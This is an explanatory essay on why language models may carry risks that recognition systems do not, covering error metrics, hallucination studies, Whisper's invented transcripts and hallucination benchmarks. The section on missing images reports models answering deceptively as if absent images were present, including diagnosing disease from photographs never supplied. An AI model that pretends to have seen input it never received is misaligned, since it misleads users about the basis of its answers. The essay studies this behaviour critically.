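# Why language models may carry risks that voice and image recognition do not, and how their reliability is assessed

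## What recognition systems and language models produce

A recognition system takes an image or a recording and produces a label, a match or a transcript. Examples include automatic captions and border gates that compare a face with a passport photograph. A language model predicts the next piece of text. Its developers first train it on a large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and act on requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Both kinds of system learn from examples and make mistakes. Whether language models' mistakes pose a different kind of risk depends a good deal on ground truth, the agreed correct answer against which people score an output. The words spoken in a recording determine the correct transcript, but there is much more room for different acceptable answers to a question typed into a chatbot.

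### From pixels to a label

To a computer, a photograph is a grid of numbers. In the university lecture *Image Classification*, Krishna (2026) gives the example of a picture 800 pixels by 600, with three colour values per pixel, each a whole number from 0 to 255. That makes 1.44 million numbers, all of which change when the camera moves. There is no obvious way to write rules that lead from these numbers to the word "cat", so engineers collect pictures that people have labelled, fix a list of allowed labels, and have a program adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the labels.

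The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, once for every label. Krishna works through a toy image of four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three labels: cat, dog and ship. The weights for "dog" are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0, plus a constant of 3.2:

1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9

The same sum with other weights gives −96.8 for "cat" and about 61 for "ship". "Dog" has the highest score, so the output is "dog". If the picture shows a cat, the weights are bad, and training adjusts them so that "cat" scores higher next time. Modern classifiers stack many such layers with other operations in between, but they still produce one score per label. A classifier with these three labels cannot output "horse" or a paragraph about horses.

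Classification error is the share of test pictures for which the system's chosen label differs from the ground truth, and accuracy is the remaining share. The best-known test, ImageNet, has 1,000 labels and 50,000 validation pictures, on which researchers usually compare systems. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that deep learning, which uses networks of many layers, cut the error on ImageNet from 26% to under 3%. Those figures come from a contest that counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the system's five best guesses. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten systems on their first guess alone, and the best was right on 91.4% of pictures.

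Even here, people supply the ground truth, and they make mistakes. Volkov and colleagues had a trained team relabel the 50,000 pictures. About 12% of the original labels were incorrect, a third of the pictures showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing on the list. Often the original label reflected the search query that had found the picture. One "pier" was a suspension bridge beside a cliff. A "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder, which the team confirmed by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. These are serious flaws in a test that the field has used since 2012. Still, the team could settle which species the snake was, because the picture showed a particular snake.

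Face matching is measured differently because its output is a yes or a no about two photographs. The matcher computes a similarity score, and the pair counts as the same person if the score reaches a threshold set by the operator. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such systems, and its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines two error rates. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing one person that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second, so the operator has to choose which error to tolerate. At an aircraft gate, a false match can let a stowaway board, while a false non-match usually means the traveller has to try again.

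The scores are not probabilities of a match, as NIST points out, and their scales vary. One developer's runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 300 to 10,000. Error rates, however, mean the same thing for every product. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a matcher that ranked 112th out of more than 350 on border photographs missed 1.08% of genuine pairs at a threshold that let through one false match in a million. At that threshold, a false match is very unlikely when a traveller is compared with one passport, but searching a database of 350,000 people requires 350,000 comparisons. If those comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be around 30%.

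### From sound to a transcript

A speech recogniser first cuts the recording into short, overlapping slices. In OpenAI's recogniser, Whisper, each slice covers 25 milliseconds and a new one begins every 10, so 30 seconds of sound become 3,000 slices. Whisper measures the energy in 128 frequency bands for each slice, according to the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). A word in ordinary conversation lasts about a quarter of a second, or 25 slices. The recogniser has to turn the measurements into a much shorter sequence of letters without knowing in advance which slices belong to which letter.

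One method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), outputs a letter for every slice of audio and then merges the repeats. Merging alone would turn "dinner" into "diner", so the method adds a blank symbol that keeps true double letters apart. Whisper instead uses an encoder, which condenses the measurements, and a decoder, which writes the transcript piece by piece, using both the sound and the text written so far. Jurafsky and Martin describe the decoder as "essentially a conditional language model", meaning that it predicts text given a recording.

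The usual score for a transcript is the word error rate. A program aligns the output with a transcript that a person has made and counts the fewest changes that turn one into the other:

word error rate = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the correct transcript

Suppose a speaker says "please move the board meeting to nine on Tuesday morning" and the recogniser outputs "please move board meeting to nine on Thursday this morning". It dropped "the" (a deletion), replaced "Tuesday" with "Thursday" (a substitution) and added "this" (an insertion). Three errors in ten spoken words give an error rate of 30%. Because insertions count, the rate can exceed 100%. Before counting, evaluators usually remove fillers such as "um" and standardise spellings so that harmless differences are not counted as errors.

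A weakness of word error rate is that it counts all word errors equally. Dropping "the" counts as much as getting the day of a meeting wrong, although only the second error would make people miss the meeting. Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers would like to give important words more weight but have not agreed on a way that works for every use. The rate also depends heavily on who is speaking and where. For systems from 2023 and 2024, their textbook gives error rates of 1.4% on clearly read audiobooks, 11% on meetings, 16.2% on interviews with speakers of African American English and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded by distant microphones. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a comparison that is kept up to date, listed 86 systems in March 2026, and the best averaged 5.42% on short English clips.

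### From a question to an answer

Now suppose that somebody types "Why is the sky blue?" into a chatbot. Software splits the question into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words; English averages about 1.3 tokens per word. From these the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, namely the probability that this token comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the lengthened text, until a token comes up that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

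P(answer | question) = P(w₁ | question) × P(w₂ | question, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | question, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the answer. The decoder of a speech recogniser follows the same formula, with the recording in place of the question.

Chatbots commonly choose each token by sampling, which means the software draws at random in proportion to the probabilities and does not always take the most probable token. Suppose an answer so far reads "The sky looks blue because air", and the candidates for the next token are "scatters" at 60%, "molecules" at 30% and "absorbs" at 10% (the figures are invented). A setting called temperature, T, sharpens or flattens these odds. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%.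 "Absorbs" begins a false explanation, and the software can draw it at either setting. If it does, the following tokens tend to fit "absorbs" and complete a grammatical but false sentence.

Because of sampling, a language model can give different answers to the same question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts in May 2025 produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

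The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous collection of text, and at every position the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a token at 60% gives a penalty of about 0.5 and one at 10% gives about 2.3. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty. The ground truth in pretraining is therefore the text itself, whether or not what it says is accurate. If a web page wrongly claims that air absorbs blue light, "absorbs" is still the correct next token for that page. Kalai and colleagues remark that any large collection of text inevitably contains errors and half-truths.

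Later training, called post-training, turns this text predictor into a system that answers questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the training program shifts the language model towards answers with high predicted ratings. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and adjusts the language model's weights directly from the comparisons. Kalai and colleagues report that both methods have reduced false statements such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. However, both methods rely on raters' judgements, and a rater who does not know the subject may well prefer the wrong answer.

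Developers also train language models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematical problems with known answers or code that must pass a set of tests. The model writes an attempt, often with a long reasoning trace (intermediate text before the final answer), and training reinforces the attempts that pass. The ground truth for these tasks is about as reliable as a classifier's, but most of what people ask chatbots cannot be checked this way.

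Many products give the language model search and other tools. The model outputs a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software runs the search or calculation and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. The answer can then be based on a document that the reader can open, but the model still writes the sentences, and they may not match the document.

Scoring the finished answer about the sky by comparing words, as for a transcript, fails badly. Suppose the reference answer is the twelve-word sentence "The sky looks blue because air scatters blue light more than red". "Short wavelengths bounce around in the atmosphere and reach the eye from all sides" is also a fair answer, but its word error rate is 117%. The rate is only 8% for "The sky looks blue because air absorbs blue light more than red", which is false. No single reference is enough, because a child, a physicist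 and a poet might each want a different good answer. The false sentence also reads just as well as the true ones, and the question contains nothing to check them against, so somebody has to know some physics or look it up to tell them apart.

The same difficulty arises with questions that have exactly one right answer. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o produced "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning"; DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout produced two other titles, with different universities and years. None of the titles was right. Each could pass for a real dissertation title, which is why these plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations, are hard to spot.

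### Products that mix the types

The same product can serve as both a language model and a recognition system. Current chatbots accept photographs and sound, and people use them as classifiers. Volkov and colleagues gave the ImageNet pictures to GPT-5.4, which reached 77.6% on the corrected labels. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, reached 91.4%.

Part of such a gap comes from the scoring. A chatbot writes free text, which somebody has to map onto the list of labels, and it sometimes gives a label outside the list even when the instructions include the list. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL on the same 31,250 pictures in several ways. Its accuracy was 71.4% when they counted every answer outside the list as an error, 74.4% when they replaced such answers with the label nearest in meaning, and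 76.7% when they gave no list and mapped the model's free answer to a label afterwards.

Speech recognition has moved towards using language models. In March 2026, six of the ten most accurate systems for short English clips on the list of Srivastav and colleagues used as their decoder a full language model, trained on large amounts of text and able to run without sound. The best CTC system came 34th, though CTC systems are much faster. Learned patterns of how sentences usually go clearly help a recogniser deal with mumbling and noise, but they also allow it to write words that nobody spoke. According to the OpenAI paper that Jurafsky and Martin excerpt, Whisper models in early development tended to add plausible but almost always incorrect names for the speakers.

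## The argument that language brings added risks

Researchers argued that language models carry risks of their own before most people had used one. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and three papers from the two years before that contain nearly all of the argument, though none sets it out in one place. Put together, it has five premises:

1. A language model's output is open-ended. It can be any text at all, whereas a classifier has to choose from its list of labels.
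2. The input often does not contain the facts that would show whether the output is true.
3. Fluency does not track truth. A false sentence can be as well written as a true one.
4. One model serves countless uses, so no set of tests covers them all.
5. Readers take the output as a statement, as though somebody who knew the subject had made it.

If these premises hold for language models but not for recognition systems, then language models carry risks that recognition systems do not. The three papers mostly defend the premises for language models and contain little comparison with recognition systems. Face matching, image classification and self-driving cars have all had failures, and some of the premises fit these systems fairly well.

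### Where the premises come from

The oldest argument concerns readers. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that people make sense of a text by imagining a writer with beliefs and intentions, even when no such writer exists. In their view, a language model joins up sequences of words according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning", and the reader supplies the meaning. They added that such text can enter a conversation without anybody being accountable for its truth. Whether language models have any grasp of meaning is still controversial, but readers can put too much trust in their text either way.

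In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a 2021 report for the AI laboratory DeepMind, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues listed 21 risks and explained why fluent text can be false. Likely text need not be correct, and the training text includes novels, jokes and deliberate lies. Removing these would not be enough, because a model that has seen only the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may still give a fair probability to "Leila owns a cat". Other sentences, such as "Obama is president", are true at one time and false at another. The models they described mostly lacked the post-training and web search of current chatbots, which make false answers less common but no easier to spot.

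They also argued that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time. Suppose a user asks each model 1,000 questions. The user soon learns to check everything the poor model says, so few of its 500 errors do harm, but stops checking the good model, so all ten of its errors get through. The argument holds only if people's vigilance falls faster than the error rate does, which would have to be tested by experiment.

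The premises about open-endedness and countless uses come mainly from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that later released Claude. They argued that a model may have abilities that its developers don't know about until some input brings them out. One of their examples was AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had adapted OpenAI's GPT-3 for role-playing. With the right inputs, players could get the game to discuss any topic.

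In another example, the researchers gave language models short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend. The models were not built for this task, and the researchers thought nobody should use them for it. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% for COMPAS, a risk score that US courts have used. When the description mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones; the ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. A developer testing the model as a chatbot would have had no reason to check for this ability or this bias.

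### How far recognition systems differ

A system with few possible outputs can still be unsafe. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after face-matching software wrongly linked a blurred still from a shop's camera to his driving-licence photograph. A face matcher cannot make up a criminal record or a motive, but a single false match was enough to put him in custody for about 30 hours. Open-ended output therefore does not necessarily lead to worse harm, but it does allow more kinds of error. A face matcher can produce only false matches and false non-matches, and its operator can estimate both rates in advance, whereas no one could list every way in which a chatbot's answer might be wrong.

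The premise about missing facts separates the two kinds of system more clearly. Williams held the still next to his face, and the detectives could see that he and the man in it looked different. The evidence that cleared him was already in the software's input. When a chatbot gives the wrong title for someone's dissertation, nothing in the question would help the user notice the error.

Recognition systems can also be wrong without any outward sign. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the change. An image classifier labelled the original "panda" with 58% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99% confidence. A high confidence score is therefore no more a guarantee of accuracy than fluent prose is, although anyone who looks at the photograph can see that the label is wrong.

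In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that language models' mistakes are especially hard to anticipate. A person who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. A language model's errors, they say, are scattered across subjects, and it is as confident when wrong as when right. They give no measurements, and they acknowledge that people share some of these oddities, since people's answers to a poll also change with the wording of the question. The panda example suggests that image recognition makes strange mistakes too.

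Recognition systems have been hard to test fully even when they had only one use. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) examined three commercial products that classified faces as male or female. Overall, the products were right on about 88% to 94% of faces, but the error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In 2019 NIST found that many face matchers produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for some groups as for others, and it now publishes the rates by group.

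Similar gaps persist in speech recognition. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) had nine recognisers transcribe about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. All nine had their highest error rate on Black speakers. The most accurate recogniser got 8.5% of Black speakers' words wrong, compared with 2.8% of white speakers' words.

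Testers of voice and image recognition systems overlooked important conditions, in some cases for years. But they knew what task each system performed, so comparing groups was straightforward once somebody thought to do it. Knowing the task also lets regulators approve medical imaging software for a specific use. A general chatbot has no single defined task, so a tester would first have to guess what people might use it for, such as predicting crimes.

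People also misplace their trust in recognition systems. The match report in the Williams case carried a warning that it was only a lead for investigators and not grounds for an arrest, The New York Times reported in 2020. Police treated it as an identification. Bender and colleagues describe another arrest, which followed an error in a language system. A Palestinian man had posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, and automatic translation turned it into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. A reader who didn't know Arabic couldn't have caught the error by looking at the original post. Language systems differ from recognition systems here in degree, because a paragraph with reasons and details gives a reader more to believe than a label does. Experimenters have since measured how readily people believe such text.

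### The comparison with self-driving cars

Missy Cummings, an automation researcher who became a senior safety adviser at the US road-safety agency in late 2021, doubts that language models are really a separate case. In the 2023 IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she argues that they rest on the same principles as driving systems. Language models estimate the next word and driving systems the next steering input, both from patterns in training data and without understanding the situation, so they should fail in similar ways.

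Her first parallel is unpredictability. A car can behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun, and a chatbot can give a different reply when the user changes the order of the words. Nobody had foreseen phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no apparent reason. By May 2022 the agency had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models. (A count of complaints does not say how often it happens per mile.)

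She also describes how these systems cope badly with uncertainty. In June 2022 a driverless taxi from the company Cruise stopped halfway through a left turn because its software predicted that an oncoming car would also turn. That car was going too fast to turn, and it hit the taxi. In March 2023 another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected the correct reading from the car's laser sensor.

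The bus crash is the best evidence for Cummings's view, because the software's prediction overrode a correct sensor reading. Language models do something very similar. The comparison is weaker in other respects. A driving system controls steering, brakes and acceleration, and a wrong action on the road is usually obvious within seconds, whereas a false sentence in a report can go unnoticed for years. Driving systems also have a standard response to doubt, which is to stop. Stopping can cause problems too, as when some 20 Cruise cars that had lost their connection trapped a motorist in a traffic jam.

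The record of self-driving cars shows that a system can be dangerous and unpredictable without producing language. Cummings writes that a language model may give you nonsense but a self-driving car can kill you. That difference depends on what people use the language model for, since bad medical advice can also kill.

### Whisper's invented transcripts

Speech recognition is a harder case for the argument, because the system produces text but the input contains the facts. OpenAI's Whisper only has to transcribe the recording, yet Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, found that it sometimes wrote sentences nobody had spoken.

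The researchers sent 13,140 audio clips to Whisper through OpenAI's online service in April and May 2023. The clips averaged ten seconds and came from AphasiaBank, an archive of research interviews with human transcripts. In 5,335 of them, the speaker had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. To find invented text, the researchers ran each clip twice, looked for pairs of transcripts that differed by several words and were longer than the human version, and checked those pairs by hand. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April, Whisper added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and in May it added one about dipping sticks in egg wash.

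At least one transcript of 187 clips, or 1.4%, contained invented text. The true figure is probably higher, because this method misses any invented text that was the same both times. Those clips produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and the researchers classed 38% of these as harmful. Some contained violence. In one case, a speaker talked about a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added a "terror knife" and several killings. Others contained made-up names, family relationships or illnesses. A smaller group mimicked an authority, with web addresses or phrases such as "Thank you for watching". In a court record or a patient's notes, any of these could do real damage, and a reader without the recording would have no reason to doubt them.

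Pauses seem to be part of the cause. Invented text appeared in 1.7% of transcripts for people with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for other speakers. The clips of people with aphasia also had more time without speech, on average 41% of the clip compared with 15%. Across all clips, those with a larger share of silence or background noise were more likely to result in invented text.

Koenecke and colleagues then ran the 187 clips through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and found no comparable inventions. They concluded that the problem was, for now, specific to OpenAI. The comparison favours the other systems, because the researchers had picked clips on which Whisper failed, and those systems might fail on different ones. But it does show that the recordings did not make invention unavoidable. OpenAI's updates to Whisper are further evidence of this, since only 12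 of the 187 clips still produced invented text when the researchers repeated the test in December 2023.

Whisper did much worse on recordings without any speech. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański and colleagues (2025) collected its responses to noises and natural sounds and listed the phrases it most often invented, so that other software could filter them out. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), the large-v3 version produced text for 40.3% of their inputs. Word error rate can't measure these errors because it divides by the number of words in the correct transcript, which is zero when there is no speech.

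The rate depends heavily on the sounds. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.9% for the same version on a different collection. They found that Whisper's internal activity already differs between recordings that lead to inventions and those that don't. Adjusting that activity cut the rate to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a modified model with over 80% fewer inventions on such audio and no loss of accuracy. But the original is still widely used, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out, and developers have trained other recognisers on its transcripts, which can pass on its faults.

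Speech recognisers other than OpenAI's also have this problem. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, tested four of them on recordings of noise, and they wrote text for between 25% and 36% of the files. A recogniser trained to take account of uncertainty in the sound wrote text for 4.5%. Echoing or badly compressed speech can also trigger the problem. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) describes recognisers turning such speech into coherent sentences about things the speaker never mentioned.

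### Descriptions of pictures that nobody supplied

A chatbot that accepts images can fail in the same way when the image is missing. OpenAI tested this in August 2025 by removing all the images from a set of questions about them. To answer honestly, a model had to point out that the image was missing. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered deceptively 87% of the time, and gpt-5-thinking 9% of the time.

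OpenAI had trained the newer model on this sort of situation by removing important content from requests and rewarding the model for reporting that it could not do the task. It is less clear how far this training carried over to other situations. On AbstentionBench, a broader test of whether models decline questions that have no proper answer, the score rose only from 44% to 53%.

In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues found much higher rates among models from late 2025. They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to the models without a picture. On average the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions that evaluators commonly use with such questions, the rate for most models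 rose to between 90% and 100%. These rates may be higher than OpenAI's 9% because the questions covered a wider range of subjects and because some model settings allowed little or no reasoning before the answer. Newer models may do better, though in this study a newer version sometimes had a higher rate than its predecessor.

The descriptions also leaned toward disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases together far outnumbered it, and heart attacks and melanoma came up often. If a patient's photograph of a mole fails to upload, the chatbot may still diagnose skin cancer, and the patient could not tell from the reply that it had received no photograph.

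Asadi and colleagues call this a mirage and distinguish it from hallucination, which they define as adding false details to a real input. Under the usual, broader definition, a mirage is an extreme hallucination, because the source that should support the answer does not exist. But the distinction is useful because the answer can still be right, which makes a correct answer about a picture weak evidence that the model used the picture. On six widely used tests of image understanding, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the researchers withheld the images. GPT-5.1 also did better in most categories when it answered as if the image were there than when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess.

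Supplying the image does not always help. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) used images of objects that lacked an essential part, such as an aeroplane without engines. Models often reported the missing part as visible, in some cases even after an external tool had indicated that it was absent. As in the Cruise bus case, they gave more weight to the object's usual shape than to the evidence. Asadi and colleagues suspect that models sometimes ignore the image altogether, and *Mirage Probes* (2026) follows up on this idea.

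### Language or generation?

If the risk came from handling language as opposed to sights and sounds, a transcription tool ought to be on the safe side of the line. An old piece of mathematics helps explain why Whisper isn't. Modern language models descend from work on speech recognition in the 1970s, as Weidinger and colleagues recount, when Frederick Jelinek's research group split the problem into two parts:

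P(text | sound) ∝ P(text) × P(sound | text)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(text) is a language model, which gives the probability of the words before anybody has heard the recording. P(sound | text) measures how well the recording fits those words. In one recording used by Ginjala and colleagues, the speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", and Whisper large-v3 transcribed it as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Suppose, using invented figures, that the second sentence is nine times as likely as the first in ordinary English. If the recording is clear and fits the first sentence 100 times better, the odds favor the first sentence by 100 to 9, a probability of about 92%. If the recording is so muffled that it fits both equally well, the second sentence has a probability of 90%. The output therefore moves closer to what people usually say as the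 recording gets less clear.

Speech recognisers no longer calculate the two parts separately, but they still have to combine evidence from the audio with information about which words are likely. The formula also suggests that systems can avoid producing false text during silence. An empty transcript is one of the possible texts, and a well-trained system should give it nearly all the probability when nobody is speaking.

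A stronger language model does not necessarily make a speech recogniser invent more words. Ginjala and colleagues compared Whisper, whose decoder learned its language from transcripts, with five recognisers built around a full language model. On 511 clips of Indian-accented English, Whisper large-v3 inserted 9.6 words for every 100 spoken, while each of the other five inserted fewer than 3.1. When the researchers blanked out parts of the recordings, Whisper inserted about 38 times as many words as the recognisers with full language models. Most of Whisper's insertions were repeated phrases.

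The exceptions were two recognisers that compressed the sound heavily before passing it to the language model, and these also produced repetitive text. The researchers concluded that the handling of the sound mattered more than the size of the language model. However, using a full language model does not solve the problem. Qwen3-ASR, which did well in these tests, was one of the recognisers that wrote text for a quarter of the noise recordings in *Whisper-Aware LLM*.

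Language models can also work without open-ended generation. When Ganguli and colleagues asked one whether a defendant would reoffend, the answer was in effect yes or no, so they could count false positives as others had done for COMPAS. The use was objectionable, but people already knew how to measure the risk. The difference in risk therefore has more to do with whether a system chooses from a short list or composes something detailed than with whether it uses language.

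The distinction between generating text and classifying inputs is not absolute. A language model generates text by choosing tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and Kalai and colleagues proved a theorem linking errors in generating statements to errors in classifying them. Classifiers may also have to answer when the input is worthless. If Krishna's toy classifier received a completely black picture, every pixel value would be zero, so it would choose the label with the largest constant. But it could output only one of three words, whereas a system that composes text could go on to describe a nonexistent dog's breed, its collar and the park behind it.

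Some of the original argument has to go. Recognition systems are not safe by comparison, their errors can be just as serious, and people trust them too readily as well. The following version fits the evidence better:

1. A system that composes its output can add detailed content that its input does not support, whether the input is a question, a recording or a picture.
2. It is more likely to do so when the input is weak or missing, or never contained the answer. Many questions to chatbots never contain the answer.
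3. The unsupported parts read like the rest, so finding them takes the original recording or picture, an independent source, or somebody who knows the subject.
4. When the same system accepts any request, people will use it for tasks on which nobody has measured how often this happens.

On this version of the argument, a system's risk depends more on the job it does than on the kind of product it is. For example, a chatbot that sorts emails into five folders has roughly the same risks as a classifier. A transcription tool that writes up a consultation full of long pauses has some of the risks of a chatbot, but the clinic can keep the recording and check the transcript against it.

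## Confident falsehood: what counts and how often it happens

Researchers have to decide what counts as a hallucination before they can measure how often language models produce one. A hallucination is a plausible statement, presented as fact, that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. For example, three chatbots made up titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation. Answers can also be wrong for other reasons, but they sound just as confident to the reader.

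### Other ways to be wrong

A lie requires a speaker who believes a statement is false and wants somebody else to believe it, whereas a hallucination requires neither. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai in three attempts, and guessing explains this much better than a plan to deceive. Some model behaviour comes closer to lying, but a wrong answer alone is not evidence of it.

An outdated answer used to be true. If a model's training text ends in June and a country changes its prime minister in July, the model will name the old one unless it searches the web. A popular error, such as the belief that people use only a tenth of their brains, was never true but is common in the training text. In both cases the model may be reproducing its training text accurately. In a reasoning slip, the model starts from correct facts but takes a wrong step, as when it adds up an invoice incorrectly.

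*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) excludes all three. It counts an output as a hallucination only if neither the model's training nor the documents it received support it, and argues that stale data and faulty reasoning should be tested separately. This separation makes sense because a web search can correct an outdated answer and a calculator can correct a sum. The definition is hard to apply, though, because outsiders rarely know what was in the training text. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, gave 1987 as the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum, which opened in 1986. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the summary drew on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that conflicted with each other. Without those links, the wrong year would have looked like an invention. Many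 tests therefore count every wrong answer, whatever caused it.

Being false about the world is different from being unfaithful to a document. If a contract contains the wrong delivery date, a faithful summary repeats the mistake. A summary with the right date would be true, but it would mislead a lawyer who needs to know what the parties signed.

An answer can also cite a source that doesn't exist, which a reader can often discover by searching for its title. If the source is real but doesn't support the claim, a reader can discover this only by reading it. Google's software, for example, found the right tourism website when asked about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, but then named the wrong river.

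An invented case shows how these kinds differ. A user pastes the minutes of a town council meeting into a chatbot. The council voted 7 to 4 to repair the library roof, and the library will close on 3 March. The minutes contain no reopening date. Over the next few questions, the chatbot gives these four answers:

1. "The library will close on 3 March and reopen in May." It does reopen in May, so the answer is true, but it is unfaithful to the minutes.
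2. "Pettifer's *A History of the Library* (2011) dates the roof to 1934." There is no such book.
3. "The council's website puts the cost at £80,000." The website is real and announces the repairs, but there is no cost on it.
4. "The repairs passed by a majority of four." The majority was three.

The answer about the majority is hard to classify. It contradicts the minutes, so a test of faithfulness would count it as a hallucination. But if the model subtracted 4 from 7 and got 4, it made a reasoning error, which Fan and colleagues would not count as one. It may also have confused the number of opponents with the margin. Nobody can tell from the answer which mistake the model made, and the user has the wrong margin either way.

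### Long answers with citations

Fan and colleagues released HalluHard in February 2026 because older tests had become too easy. With web search, GPT-5-thinking correctly answers 95.1% of the questions on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and about 3% of that test is faulty. HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The research questions come from papers published up to 2023, so that the models would probably have seen them in training. Half of those papers are obscure, with 5 to 30 citations.

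A second language model plays the user. It reads the conversation so far and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

Checking the answers takes several steps. For law, research and medicine, a language model extracts individual claims along with the sources cited for them, and the researchers sample five claims per answer. Software searches the web for evidence in up to five rounds and opens the full text of promising sources, including PDFs. A language model then judges whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination:

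hallucination rate = 100 × hallucinated claims ÷ claims checked

Programming answers seldom cite anything, so the checker looks for invented packages, imports and functions, such as "read_jsonl" in pandas, a popular Python library that has no such function. The rate is the share of answers that contain at least one invention.

Because checking is expensive, the researchers used only 100 opening questions in each of the three fields with citations, which gave up to 1,500 claims per field for each model. They used all 200 programming questions, which gave 600 answers.

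To test the automatic checker, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours judging more than 120 claims by hand. The checker matched their agreed verdict 97.0% of the time on whether the source was right and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on whether the source supported the claim in 92.5% of cases, so some of these judgements are difficult. All the claims came from ten answers about research papers, which is a small sample for deciding whether to trust the checker in law and medicine too.

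The table gives the percentage of claims, or of answers for programming, that counted as hallucinations.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
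| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

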